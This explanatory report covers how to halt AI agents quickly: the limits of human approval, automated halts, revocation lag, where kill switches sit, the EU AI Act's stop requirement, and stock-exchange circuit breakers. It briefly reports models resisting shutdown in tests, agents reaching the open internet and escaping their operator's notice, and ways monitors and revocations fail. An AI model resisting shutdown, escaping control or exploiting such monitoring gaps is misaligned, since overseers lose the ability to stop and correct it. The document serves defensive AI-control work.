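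Over-trust is harder to fix with training or louder alarms. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. People who over-trust a system in this way are poor judges of when to step in. Ghanem also notes that reviewers who see the machine's output before forming their own view are no longer an independent check. Showing them the evidence first is a simple remedy.

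Approval requests can also wear people down. Experienced Claude Code users turn approvals off more often than beginners, which could be due to fatigue or to having learned when the agent is reliable. Anthropic's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even genuine approval may give people little control over what an AI system does. *Delegation Without Living Governance* describes a 2025 hacking operation in which people chose the targets and approved each escalation, but saw only summaries of what the AI system did in between.

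The volume of requests would be a problem even if reviewers never tired. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. If reviewing one action properly takes 20 seconds, a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day needs about 56 hours of reviewing a day, or seven full-time reviewers. If only irreversible actions need approval, and these make up the 0.8% that Anthropic found, reviewers receive 80 requests a day, which take less than half an hour in total. The company must still be able to recognise irreversible actions before they happen.

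A company might instead have another AI system do the supervising, since it can keep up. The risk is that the supervisor has the same blind spots. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software faults:

P(error gets through) = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the agent and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 10% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of errors. If their weaknesses are unrelated, 1% of tasks end in an undetected error. Now suppose one task in ten is hard for both, with error and miss rates of 55% on those tasks and 5% on the rest. Both rates still average 10% across tasks, but 3.25% of tasks end in an undetected error, more than three times as many.

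Ghanem hypothesizes that AI systems of similar origin fail together when they build, defend and test software, and cites studies that found correlated errors between models. In a small example described in *Regulating AI Agents*, Anthropic improved an AI-run vending machine business, partly by adding a second agent as its "CEO". At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the supervised system still lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Simple fixed checks, such as a ban on selling below cost, are just as fast and don't share a language model's weaknesses.

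### Authorising automatic intervention in advance

When people are too slow to decide during an incident, an accountable person can set limits beforehand within which a machine may intervene immediately.

For example, a company's head of security might sign a rule that if an agent contacts a server outside an approved list, the monitor cuts the agent's network access for two hours and pages the engineer on call. A program can measure the trigger. The cut-off lasts longer than the engineer should need to decide, just as a nuclear safety system must work without help until the operators are ready. If the alarm was false, the company loses up to two hours of the agent's work. Deleting the agent's files or closing a customer's account would be much harder to undo, so the rule leaves those decisions to people.

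Such a rule could have helped in July. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet more than 26 hours before the first action that Hugging Face recovered, so an automatic cut-off would have had ample time to work, provided the monitor registered the connection.

Ghanem proposes five criteria for how much a machine may do alone: how serious the consequences are, whether the action is reversible, how urgent it is, whether someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary may be trying to manipulate the system. Cutting an agent's network access does well on most of these, but the last is a problem because an attacker who learns the trigger can set it off deliberately. Ghanem doesn't want people involved in every task. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. In Ghanem's view, people are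 still needed to decide what the system should do, to be accountable for it, and to stop it as a last resort.

A common objection is that nobody can write rules for situations they haven't imagined. *Delegation Without Living Governance* argues that people writing a rule in 2024 cannot anticipate what an agent will decide in 2026. It cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates. It also argues that systems tend to fail by gradual drift, which a rule against single bad actions would miss. The paper proposes continuous oversight while the system runs, but offers no data on whether this works better.

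The objection is strong against rules that list forbidden behaviour, but weaker against limits on effects. American nuclear plants introduced emergency procedures based on symptoms so that operators can respond to what the instruments show before they know the cause. Similarly, a cap on an agent's total daily payments works whether the agent has misread an invoice or fallen for a fraud, and it also catches a slow drift in spending. However, some harm doesn't change any measured quantity, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which a limit on volume would have let through.

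### Slowing the agent down

The other approach is to give people more time by making the agent slower. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent can take in a given period, and so caps the damage before a response:

maximum loss = actions per minute × response latency in minutes × loss per action

A company can use this formula to choose the limit. For example, a company that can tolerate a loss of $10,000 and takes 12 minutes to respond can let its agent make at most five $2,000 payments in any 12 minutes. The limit has to apply to all of the company's agents together, since hundreds may be working in parallel.

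Rate limits don't help when a single action does all the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. For these actions, a company needs a waiting period longer than the time it takes to respond, even on a weekend. Suppose an agent requests a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday and the waiting period is four hours. If the clock runs continuously, the data is deleted at 9 p.m., when the office is empty. If only working hours count, starting at 9 a.m., the deletion can't happen before 1 p.m. on Monday. The waiting period prevents the harm, rather than just delaying it, only if somebody learns of the request and can cancel it in time.

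People often use agents for their speed, so delays can destroy much of their value. For most work the loss should be small, because only the minority of actions that are irreversible have to wait. An agent can draft, test and revise a program at full speed and pause only before it overwrites the version that customers use. But an agent that defends a network against fast-spreading intruders would be useless if it had to wait four hours to act. It needs advance authorisation to isolate a machine at once, and staff can reconnect the machine if the agent was wrong. Actions that are both urgent and irreversible are the hardest to govern, because people can neither delay them nor correct them afterwards. A company that cannot rehearse them as thoroughly as airlines rehearse TCAS responses has good reason not to give them to an agent.

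A more serious objection is that a company that slows its agents may lose customers to a less careful competitor, whose agents then do more of the work. A common rule removes this disadvantage among the companies it covers, as the shared European standard does for reactor operators. Whether anyone can impose such a rule depends on where the agents interact. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under a single organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority exists. A company can slow all of its own agents, and a marketplace can require the same delay of every participant.

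On the open internet, a careful operator cannot slow a rival's agents, but the organisations that receive the agents' requests can. A website can limit how many forms it accepts per minute, and a bank can hold a payment, no matter who runs the agent.

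## Automated halts in agent systems

A website or a bank can limit an agent only once the agent reaches it. The company that runs the agent can intervene earlier, and if a program does so without waiting for a person, the halt can take less than a second. It has five steps:

1. A signal crosses a limit, for instance when an agent contacts a server outside its approved list.
2. A rule selects the response.
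3. A component outside the model blocks the agent's next action or withdraws its access.
4. Running tasks reach a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm, including harm caused by the stop.
5. Someone confirms the result.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the halt should not depend on the model's cooperation.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, timed automated halts in a system of agents spread across three sites. When an agent tried to exceed its permissions, a detector raised an alert after a median of 0.14 seconds. The controls then took a median of 0.18 seconds to take effect at every site, and no more than 0.55 seconds in nine runs out of ten. By comparison, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours to begin a halt after an alert on 19 July.

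### What keeps running after a stop

Stopping the agent that made a mistake is often not enough, because other agents may already have used its output. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues put a wrong entry into the schedule of a smart-home assistant. By the time an alert came 15 seconds later, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong commands to a lamp. Blocking the faulty schedule at that point did not help, because the assistant had already stored it in memory and sent 13 more wrong commands.

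The controls in common agent software tend to stop too little or too much. In 42 test runs with Google's A2A software, which lets agents work together, cancelling only the faulty agent prevented all further harm in 12 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but lost all the healthy work that was at risk. Airlock records which agent has read what and stops only the work that the error has reached. It prevented further harm in all 42 runs and kept a median of 83% of the healthy work on its simpler setting and 100% on its finer one.

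These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. The experimenters supplied the alerts, so the comparison measures containment, not detection. On the finer setting, the smart-home assistant lost access to the lamp but kept answering questions from the bad schedule, about 33 times per run. When the researchers enlarged the system to 63 sites, the records Airlock needs arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, and Airlock prevented all further harm in only one of 22 runs.

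An agent sometimes keeps acting even after it receives a stop command. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the software on which developers build agents. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, another action that the agent had launched in the same step went ahead during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" could be too late to prevent it. Some frameworks also let actions take effect after reporting a cancellation or timeout. When Khan had real models run tasks designed to expose the problem, it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural tasks, the frameworks still had the flaw, but it seldom had an effect because the models made their changes one at a time.

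Other actions are already beyond the company's control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and that only the service carrying out the request can cancel it. Revocation also can't recall information that someone has already received.

An abrupt stop can also cause harm. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, gives the example of process plants, where operators must shut equipment down in a set order because stopping it abruptly could cause the release they want to prevent. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records might leave some of them in neither system. A safe halt would let the agent finish or undo the move while blocking new tasks. Restarting also needs care, because if a purchase went through just before the halt and the agent repeats it afterwards,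 the company buys the item twice.

### Confirming that the halt worked

The confirmation has to test whether the harmful actions stopped, not whether the message arrived. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
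5. The gateways, which pass the agent's calls on to its tools, begin to refuse them.
6. The calls have no further effect.

In one experiment, two receivers each controlled four gateways. The researchers broke the link between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked the agents' access. Both receivers confirmed and stored the revocation, yet 112 of 225 later calls still took effect. That share doesn't measure how often such faults happen in practice, because it matches the number of calls routed through the four disconnected gateways. But a company that treated the receivers' confirmation as proof that the halt was complete would have missed those 112 calls.

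Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why common signs that a shutdown has worked are unreliable. Jobs that a program has queued may still run after it exits, and a credential that the agent derived from another may still work after the issuer revokes the original. Zhu and Wang propose that a shutdown system report one of three results (stopped, not stopped or unknown) and never change "unknown" to "stopped" merely because time has passed.

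### Checking before or after an action

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm entirely, but it delays harmless actions as well as harmful ones. Monitoring afterwards can be based on the action's actual effects, but it lets at least that one action through.

Checking an agent's actions before they run can add very little delay. Khan built an external gate that holds each action until the rules or a person allow it, which adds about one millisecond per change. The gate blocked every violation Khan had found in six frameworks, as long as every action had to pass through it. Asking a second language model to judge each action takes longer, about 0.6 seconds in one set of tests. That would slow an agent that needs six seconds to produce an action by 10%.

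Monitoring in parallel doesn't slow the agent, but the harm then depends on how fast the agent acts. If an agent sends one email a second and the monitor needs seven seconds to recognise a problem, about seven more emails go out after the first. Irreversible actions should therefore be checked before the agent takes them.

How quickly an agent halts also depends on how often its software checks for a stop command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), on the software that connects a model to its tools, contrasts checking once per step with checking before each tool starts. Suppose a step runs five tools in a row for two seconds each, and the command arrives during the first. Software that checks once per step will still run the other four, which takes another eight seconds. Checking before each tool prevents this but requires a few more checks.

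### AIR: checking and repairing after the action

*AIR* combines both kinds of check. Each of its rules specifies a tool that triggers it, a condition in plain language and instructions for repair. For example, after an agent runs Python code, one rule checks whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy, looks for others and ends its task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans before they run.

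The researchers tested AIR with three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5: a programming agent given 750 risky tasks, a simulated household robot given 250 and a browser agent given 210. The agents often refused or failed, so only 757 of the tasks led to an incident. AIR detected 729 of them, or 96%. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Agent | Agent's own running time | Check | Containment and repair | Writing a new rule |
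|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10.2 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 49.3 |
| Household robot | 20.8 | 8.6 | 22.2 | 94.0 |
| Browser | 74.3 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 36.3 |

From the trigger to the end of the repair, AIR took a total of 17 seconds for the programming agent, 31 for the robot and 38 for the browser agent, faster than any on-call engineer could respond. But AIR checks only after each action, so when the programming agent deleted a file or posted one online, AIR could only write a rule for next time. Writing the rule took up to a minute and a half, long enough for another agent to make the same mistake.

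Safe tasks also took longer with AIR. The robot's average time rose from 27.4 to 39.6 seconds (44%) and the browser agent's from 64.8 to 90.6 seconds (40%). AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although a sample of this size can't rule out a rate of about 3%. The browser agent completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks, so AIR may have had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

Without a written repair plan, the robot had to work out for itself what to do, and its average response time rose from 22 to 29 seconds while its success rate fell from 92% to 81%. AIR's main weakness is that it relies on the agent that caused the incident to recognise and repair it. That may be good enough for honest mistakes, but to guard against an uncooperative model, AIR also needs an external halt.

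### SafetyDrift: warning before the violation

Some harm builds up over steps that each look acceptable, as when an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, try to predict such violations before they happen. Their monitor assigns the agent to one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", based on the most sensitive data it has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. From earlier runs they estimated how often agents move from each level to each other level in one step, and arranged these probabilities in a table P. Then:

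probability of a violation within h steps from level i = the entry of P^h in row i, column "violated"

P^h is the table multiplied by itself h times. An agent at the "mild" level has a 13% chance of a violation on its next step and a 46% chance within five steps. The monitor uses a separate table for each type of task and intervenes when the probability exceeds a threshold.

On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged four of 34 safe runs (11.8%). Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. At ten seconds a step, that leaves 37 seconds, which is ample time for an automatic hold but too little for an engineer to wake up and respond. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

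However, the advantage may have little to do with following the agent's steps. Across all 357 runs in the study, every communication task and 80% of data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of programming and system administration tasks. A crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start would have done about as well as the monitor, catching 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flagging 20 of 171 safe runs (11.7%). To establish that the monitor can predict violations, researchers would have to show that it can distinguish safe from unsafe runs of the same type of task.

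The labels are also rough, because the monitor detects that an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data but not whether the agent removed that data first. Some "violations" may therefore have been harmless. All the tasks took place in a simulated environment, and more than half of the test runs ended in a violation. If only one run in a hundred ended in a violation, the same error rates would produce about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

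Dhodapkar and Pishori report that a check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. But fixed rules could classify only 85% of the steps, and a language model had to classify the rest. If each language model call takes 588 milliseconds, as the step-by-step judge did, the average check takes about 88 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to run before every action.

### Where to apply the halt

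A company can interrupt an agent at several points, from the model it uses to the chips it runs on. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) stress in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for the research centre CSET, that each point has an owner with technical control over it, who may be neither the developer nor the user of the AI system. The timings for tools in the table come from Khan and from Zhan and colleagues. The other timings are estimates based on how each mechanism works.

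| Place | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer or cloud provider | At the agent's next request to the model, usually within seconds; tools already running continue | From one customer to every user of the model |
| User account | Agent's operator or the service holding the account | When a service next checks the credential, from at once to hours | Everything else that uses the account |
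| Tool | Whoever runs the tool or its gateway | Milliseconds to a few seconds | Other work that needs the tool |
| Network | Network administrator or internet provider | Seconds once someone knows the address; local programs continue | From one address to a whole organisation |
| Data centre | Its operator | Seconds to minutes after the order | Every customer's work there |
| Chip | Usually the data centre's operator | Seconds, if the operator knows which chips the agent uses | Other work on the chip; the agent may continue on another |

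Halts close to the agent's action are usually faster and less disruptive, but they cover less. Blocking a payment tool stops the payments, but the agent can still send emails. Blocking the model service stops the agent from choosing any new action, but it can affect many people who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, as Perez recounts, Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

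Feldgoise and colleagues recommend working out, before ordering a halt, where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. A company can answer most of these questions in advance for its own agents, for example by recording which gateway serves which tool and whom to call at its cloud provider. The questions are much harder to answer for an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge, because each system owner may see only part of the activity, as in the Hugging Face breach.

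### Revocation lag and permissions that expire

An agent can often keep using a credential after it has been revoked, because many services temporarily cache the result of an earlier validity check. This delay, the revocation lag, lasts until the service checks again or the credential expires.

One remedy is to check the credential with its issuer at every use. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers the small delay to each transaction acceptable in most cases. The alternative is a permission that lapses unless the issuer renews it, for example every five minutes. To stop the agent, the issuer simply refuses the next renewal. Apart from actions already under way, this gives a firm limit:

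maximum revocation lag = renewal interval

If the decision to revoke is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, the average lag is half the interval. The table applies this to the earlier example of an agent that wrongly pays out $2,000 every ten seconds, and also shows the load on the issuer if a company has 1,000 such agents.

| Renewal | Longest lag | Most payments after revocation | Greatest loss after revocation | Requests to the issuer per second |
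|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 60 minutes | 360 | $720,000 | 0.3 |
| Every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 | $60,000 | 3.3 |
| Every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 | $6,000 | 33 |
| Check at every payment | None | 0 | $0 | 100 |

The lag adds to the time needed for detection and decision. If a company detects the error after one minute, takes another ten to decide and then waits up to five for the permission to lapse, the payments can continue for 16 minutes and cost $192,000. Shortening the interval to 30 seconds saves up to $54,000. Shortening it further saves at most another $6,000, far less than a faster decision could save.

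Expiry also works when a stop message gets lost. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the four disconnected gateways would have refused the agents within five minutes if permissions had needed renewal that often. But a failure at the issuer stops every agent that depends on it, including those doing nothing wrong, so the company has to make sure that such a stop leaves its agents in a safe state.

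Delegation can extend how long agents keep working after a permission is revoked. Suppose an agent with a five-minute permission gives a helper a new five-minute permission just before its own expires, and the helper does the same for a second helper. The second helper could keep working for almost 15 minutes after the revocation. The issuer can prevent this by making every delegated permission expire no later than the one it came from. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation along such chains a largely unsolved problem when services accept permissions without contacting the issuer. It suggests limiting the number of operations instead of relying on time alone. A permission for five payments of $2,000 caps the loss at $10,000, however late the revocation arrives.

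Revocation is easier to automate when it is easy to reverse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating a suspended credential differently from a retired one. A monitor could then suspend an agent's credential after an unusual pattern of calls, and a person could restore it or retire it permanently.

### Tiered circuit breakers

A company can also match the strength of the halt to the strength of the signal. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes this for markets in which many agents trade and delegate work to one another. Its circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would respond to market-wide measurements as well as to single agents. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new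 tools unusually fast.

The mildest responses would raise transaction costs or limit the request rate of particular agents or parts of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Every halt would trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Tiers allow action on weaker evidence. If trading rises to twice its normal rate, the cause may be harmless, and in that case a rate limit does little harm. Waiting for a tenfold rise before doing anything would reduce false alarms but give a real cascade more time to spread. The proposal names no numerical limits and reports no tests, so it is unclear how well such signals would distinguish a cascade from a busy day. Somebody would also have to decide beforehand which activity counts as essential.

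Tomašev and colleagues want a record of every sub-task an agent has handed to others, so that a halt can stop those too. Airlock keeps such a record, and its trouble at 63 sites suggests that keeping one current for a whole market would be difficult. The halt might take a second, but the pause would last as long as the analysis, which could take hours.

### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require providers to give the people overseeing such a system a way to interrupt it. This must be a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

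The mention of a safe state is useful because it rules out cutting the power where that would cause harm. But Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state or say who may order a stop, on what evidence, and when the system may resume. The Act also doesn't say who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Article 26(5) obliges organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it when they have reason to consider it a risk, but it doesn't settle these points either. Article 14(4)(e) sets no time limit, so its wording doesn't distinguish a one-second halt from a one-hour halt. When an agent works in several companies' systems, it is also unclear whether the provider's button must stop tasks the agent has already handed to others.

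Even a clearly marked stop button can go unused. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a station near Boston in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button beside them, and the man later died. Anyone there could have pressed it, but nobody had a specific duty to.

Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle in cases of misinformation or economic harm was usually that no one had clear authority to order it. In cases involving physical systems and agents, the obstacle was usually a lack of technical means.

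## Trading halts and kill switches on stock and futures exchanges

Exchange rules specify who may stop trading, on what evidence, and when it may resume, but the EU AI Act doesn't specify these things for AI systems. American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, so there is a long record of automatic halts, including some that went badly.

### From a single order to the whole market

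The fastest control checks each order before it reaches the market. Traders reach an exchange through a broker. Under a 2010 rule that the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) summarises, the broker needs controls to block orders that look wrong, repeat earlier ones or exceed a preset credit or capital limit. (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.)

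A kill switch cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. The American rule doesn't mention one, but the EU requires one. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must also know, before any problem arises, which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The regulation also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders before they leave the firm, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds.

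Price bands trigger trading pauses in individual stocks. Under the US Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, each stock has a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. A large company's stock that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price reaches either limit, traders have 15 seconds to fill or withdraw the orders there. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it.

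The band follows the average price, so it catches sudden moves but not slow ones. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its price stays roughly 3% below the average, well inside a 5% band. The share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

The market-wide breaker halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The table lists the current limits from the LULD Plan and the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

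| US control | What sets it off | Delay before it acts | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's check | An order breaks a price, size or capital limit | None | Other orders continue |
| Firm's kill switch | A person or a preset loss | As long as the decision takes | When the firm reconnects |
| Price band for one share | Price stays at the edge of its band, usually 5% or 10% from the average | 15 seconds | After 5 minutes, or 10 if extended |
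| Market-wide breaker, levels 1 and 2 | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | Almost none | Auctions after at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide breaker, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Almost none | Next trading day |

The first two market-wide levels can each halt trading only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

Trading restarts after a halt through an auction. Investors can enter and cancel orders during the halt, and the exchange then picks a single price at which to match them. On two of the NYSE group's exchanges, if the auction price would be too extreme, the software waits another five minutes and accepts a wider range of prices. On the NYSE itself, a market maker can run the auction by hand, so some stocks reopen later than others.

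European exchanges must also be able to halt trading after a sharp price move. *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026) describes how Euronext handles an order that would push a share's price out of its permitted range. The exchange may fill only part of the order, or it may put the share into "reservation mode" and restart trading with an auction.

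### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The report on the 2010 flash crash, which the SEC and the US futures regulator published that September, begins with one large order. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

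By 2:45:27 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buyers' orders had shrunk to under 1% of their morning level. One second later, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange CME paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. According to the IFM, an educational body for the futures industry, the safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls far enough.

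The E-mini's price stabilised when trading resumed and then recovered, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. The five-second pause was too short for people to decide anything but long enough for other trading programs to submit buy orders. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, which takes longer to interpret than missing orders take to replace.

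Individual shares kept falling. The NYSE had slowed trading in several of them, but other exchanges hadn't, so orders went there instead. By CME Group's account, Procter & Gamble reached its low 83 seconds after the NYSE slowed trading in it, and Accenture traded at one cent after 104 seconds. CME ran the futures market and had an interest in showing that the disorder came from elsewhere, but the official report also found a separate problem in the shares. Many firms' trading programs had paused or withdrawn to protect the firms when prices looked wrong, which together left some shares with almost no bids except placeholder quotes at absurd prices.

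The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. An exchange can reverse trades like this because it has a complete record of them and authority over both parties.

The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered because the market had fallen about 9%, short of the 10% then required for the first halt. Regulators introduced trading pauses for individual stocks that applied on every exchange and later, according to the SEC, replaced them with the price bands. They also lowered the first market-wide limit to 7%.

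### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of faulty software. A technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

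The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., well before the harm, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails naming the old function. Nobody acted on the emails before the market opened at 9:30, partly because Knight had never intended them as alerts.

Senior staff noticed the problem fairly quickly after the opening, when they saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to customers' orders. But the account mixed positions from several sources, so they couldn't tell where the large ones came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started sending faulty orders too.

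The delay therefore came from deciding to stop. Knight tried to find the cause before disconnecting the system, although disconnecting it required no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when its staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An automatic limit would have made the decision unnecessary. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but its order system didn't enforce it, and the monitoring screen didn't even display it. The company ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning them:

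$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At this average pace, an enforced limit would have stopped the trading within about a second. The account also held ordinary unmatched trades, so such a low limit might have caused false halts, but a limit a hundred times higher would still have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

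The rule requiring brokers to have such limits was already in force. Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that it met the rule, but it had not considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In a smaller accident in October 2011, Knight had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, and afterward it fixed only the system involved.

Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid a $12 million penalty. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and connected its capital limits to order entry. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report failures, but it doesn't cover most brokers. The EU's kill-switch requirement addresses Knight's problem more directly, but it still relies on someone to activate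 the switch.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, and the regulator suspended it on the evening of 7 January. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, it reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed, and the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total that day.

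Chinese officials partly blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) recounts that the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this mechanism. A trader who has to sell today and fears a halt may accept a bad price now rather than risk not selling at all. More people then sell near the limit, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

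China's design gave sellers an unusually strong reason to hurry because only two percentage points separated the first halt from a shutdown for the rest of the day, compared with 13 points in the United States. The weakening yuan and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors also contributed to the fall. The two days can't show how far the market would have fallen without a breaker.

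Chinese price limits for single shares offer many more cases, but the results conflict. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* found that the longer a share had been illiquid (hard to trade), the greater the volume of sell orders, and took this as confirmation of the magnet effect. That evidence is indirect, because bad news about a company could cause both the illiquidity and the sell orders. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) studied ordinary shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2000 to 2011 and found that trading instead tended to calm down as a price approached its limit, especially when the price was falling. The second study is the better test because it follows prices before the limit takes effect.

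Concern about the magnet effect has recently extended beyond shares. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) argues that when people bet on events with borrowed money, a halt creates a known boundary, and traders may rush to trade before it. The argument is plausible for any halt whose timing people can predict.

### What happened in March 2020

The current US market-wide circuit breaker was first triggered in March 2020, when the pandemic caused four level 1 halts in ten days. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), which made the rules permanent, reviews a study of these halts conducted by the exchanges and industry advisers. Trading stopped on time in all of the more than 9,000 listed securities. Those in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the rest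 within 30.

The index fell further after every halt, to daily lows between 8% and just over 12% below the previous close. The exchanges concluded that traders had not been drawn to the 7% or 13% limits. They also cited 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then rose without reaching 7%.

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the limit, which is what the magnet effect predicts. However, a breaker halts trading only if the market keeps falling to the limit, so a sample of halts leaves out similar falls that reversed just before it. There is also very little data from before the halts, because three of the four came near the start of trading, one of them a second after the opening bell.

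*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the exchanges' trade body, used detailed records of trades and quotes from the four days. It found that traders held back just before the halts, and that returns stabilised and trading became cheaper afterwards. Li and Yao, in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in one group with changes in another over the same period. They found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped overall.

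The two studies may be compatible, since the first minutes after a halt can be rough even if the following hour is calmer. The SEC was more cautious than either study and judged the evidence that the halts had calmed the market inconclusive, noting that volatility usually falls after the first part of the trading day anyway. It found that the halts had caused no apparent harm. The best-supported benefit of a market-wide halt is therefore that everyone stops and restarts together, and it is still uncertain whether people panic less.

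### When a fixed limit stops fitting

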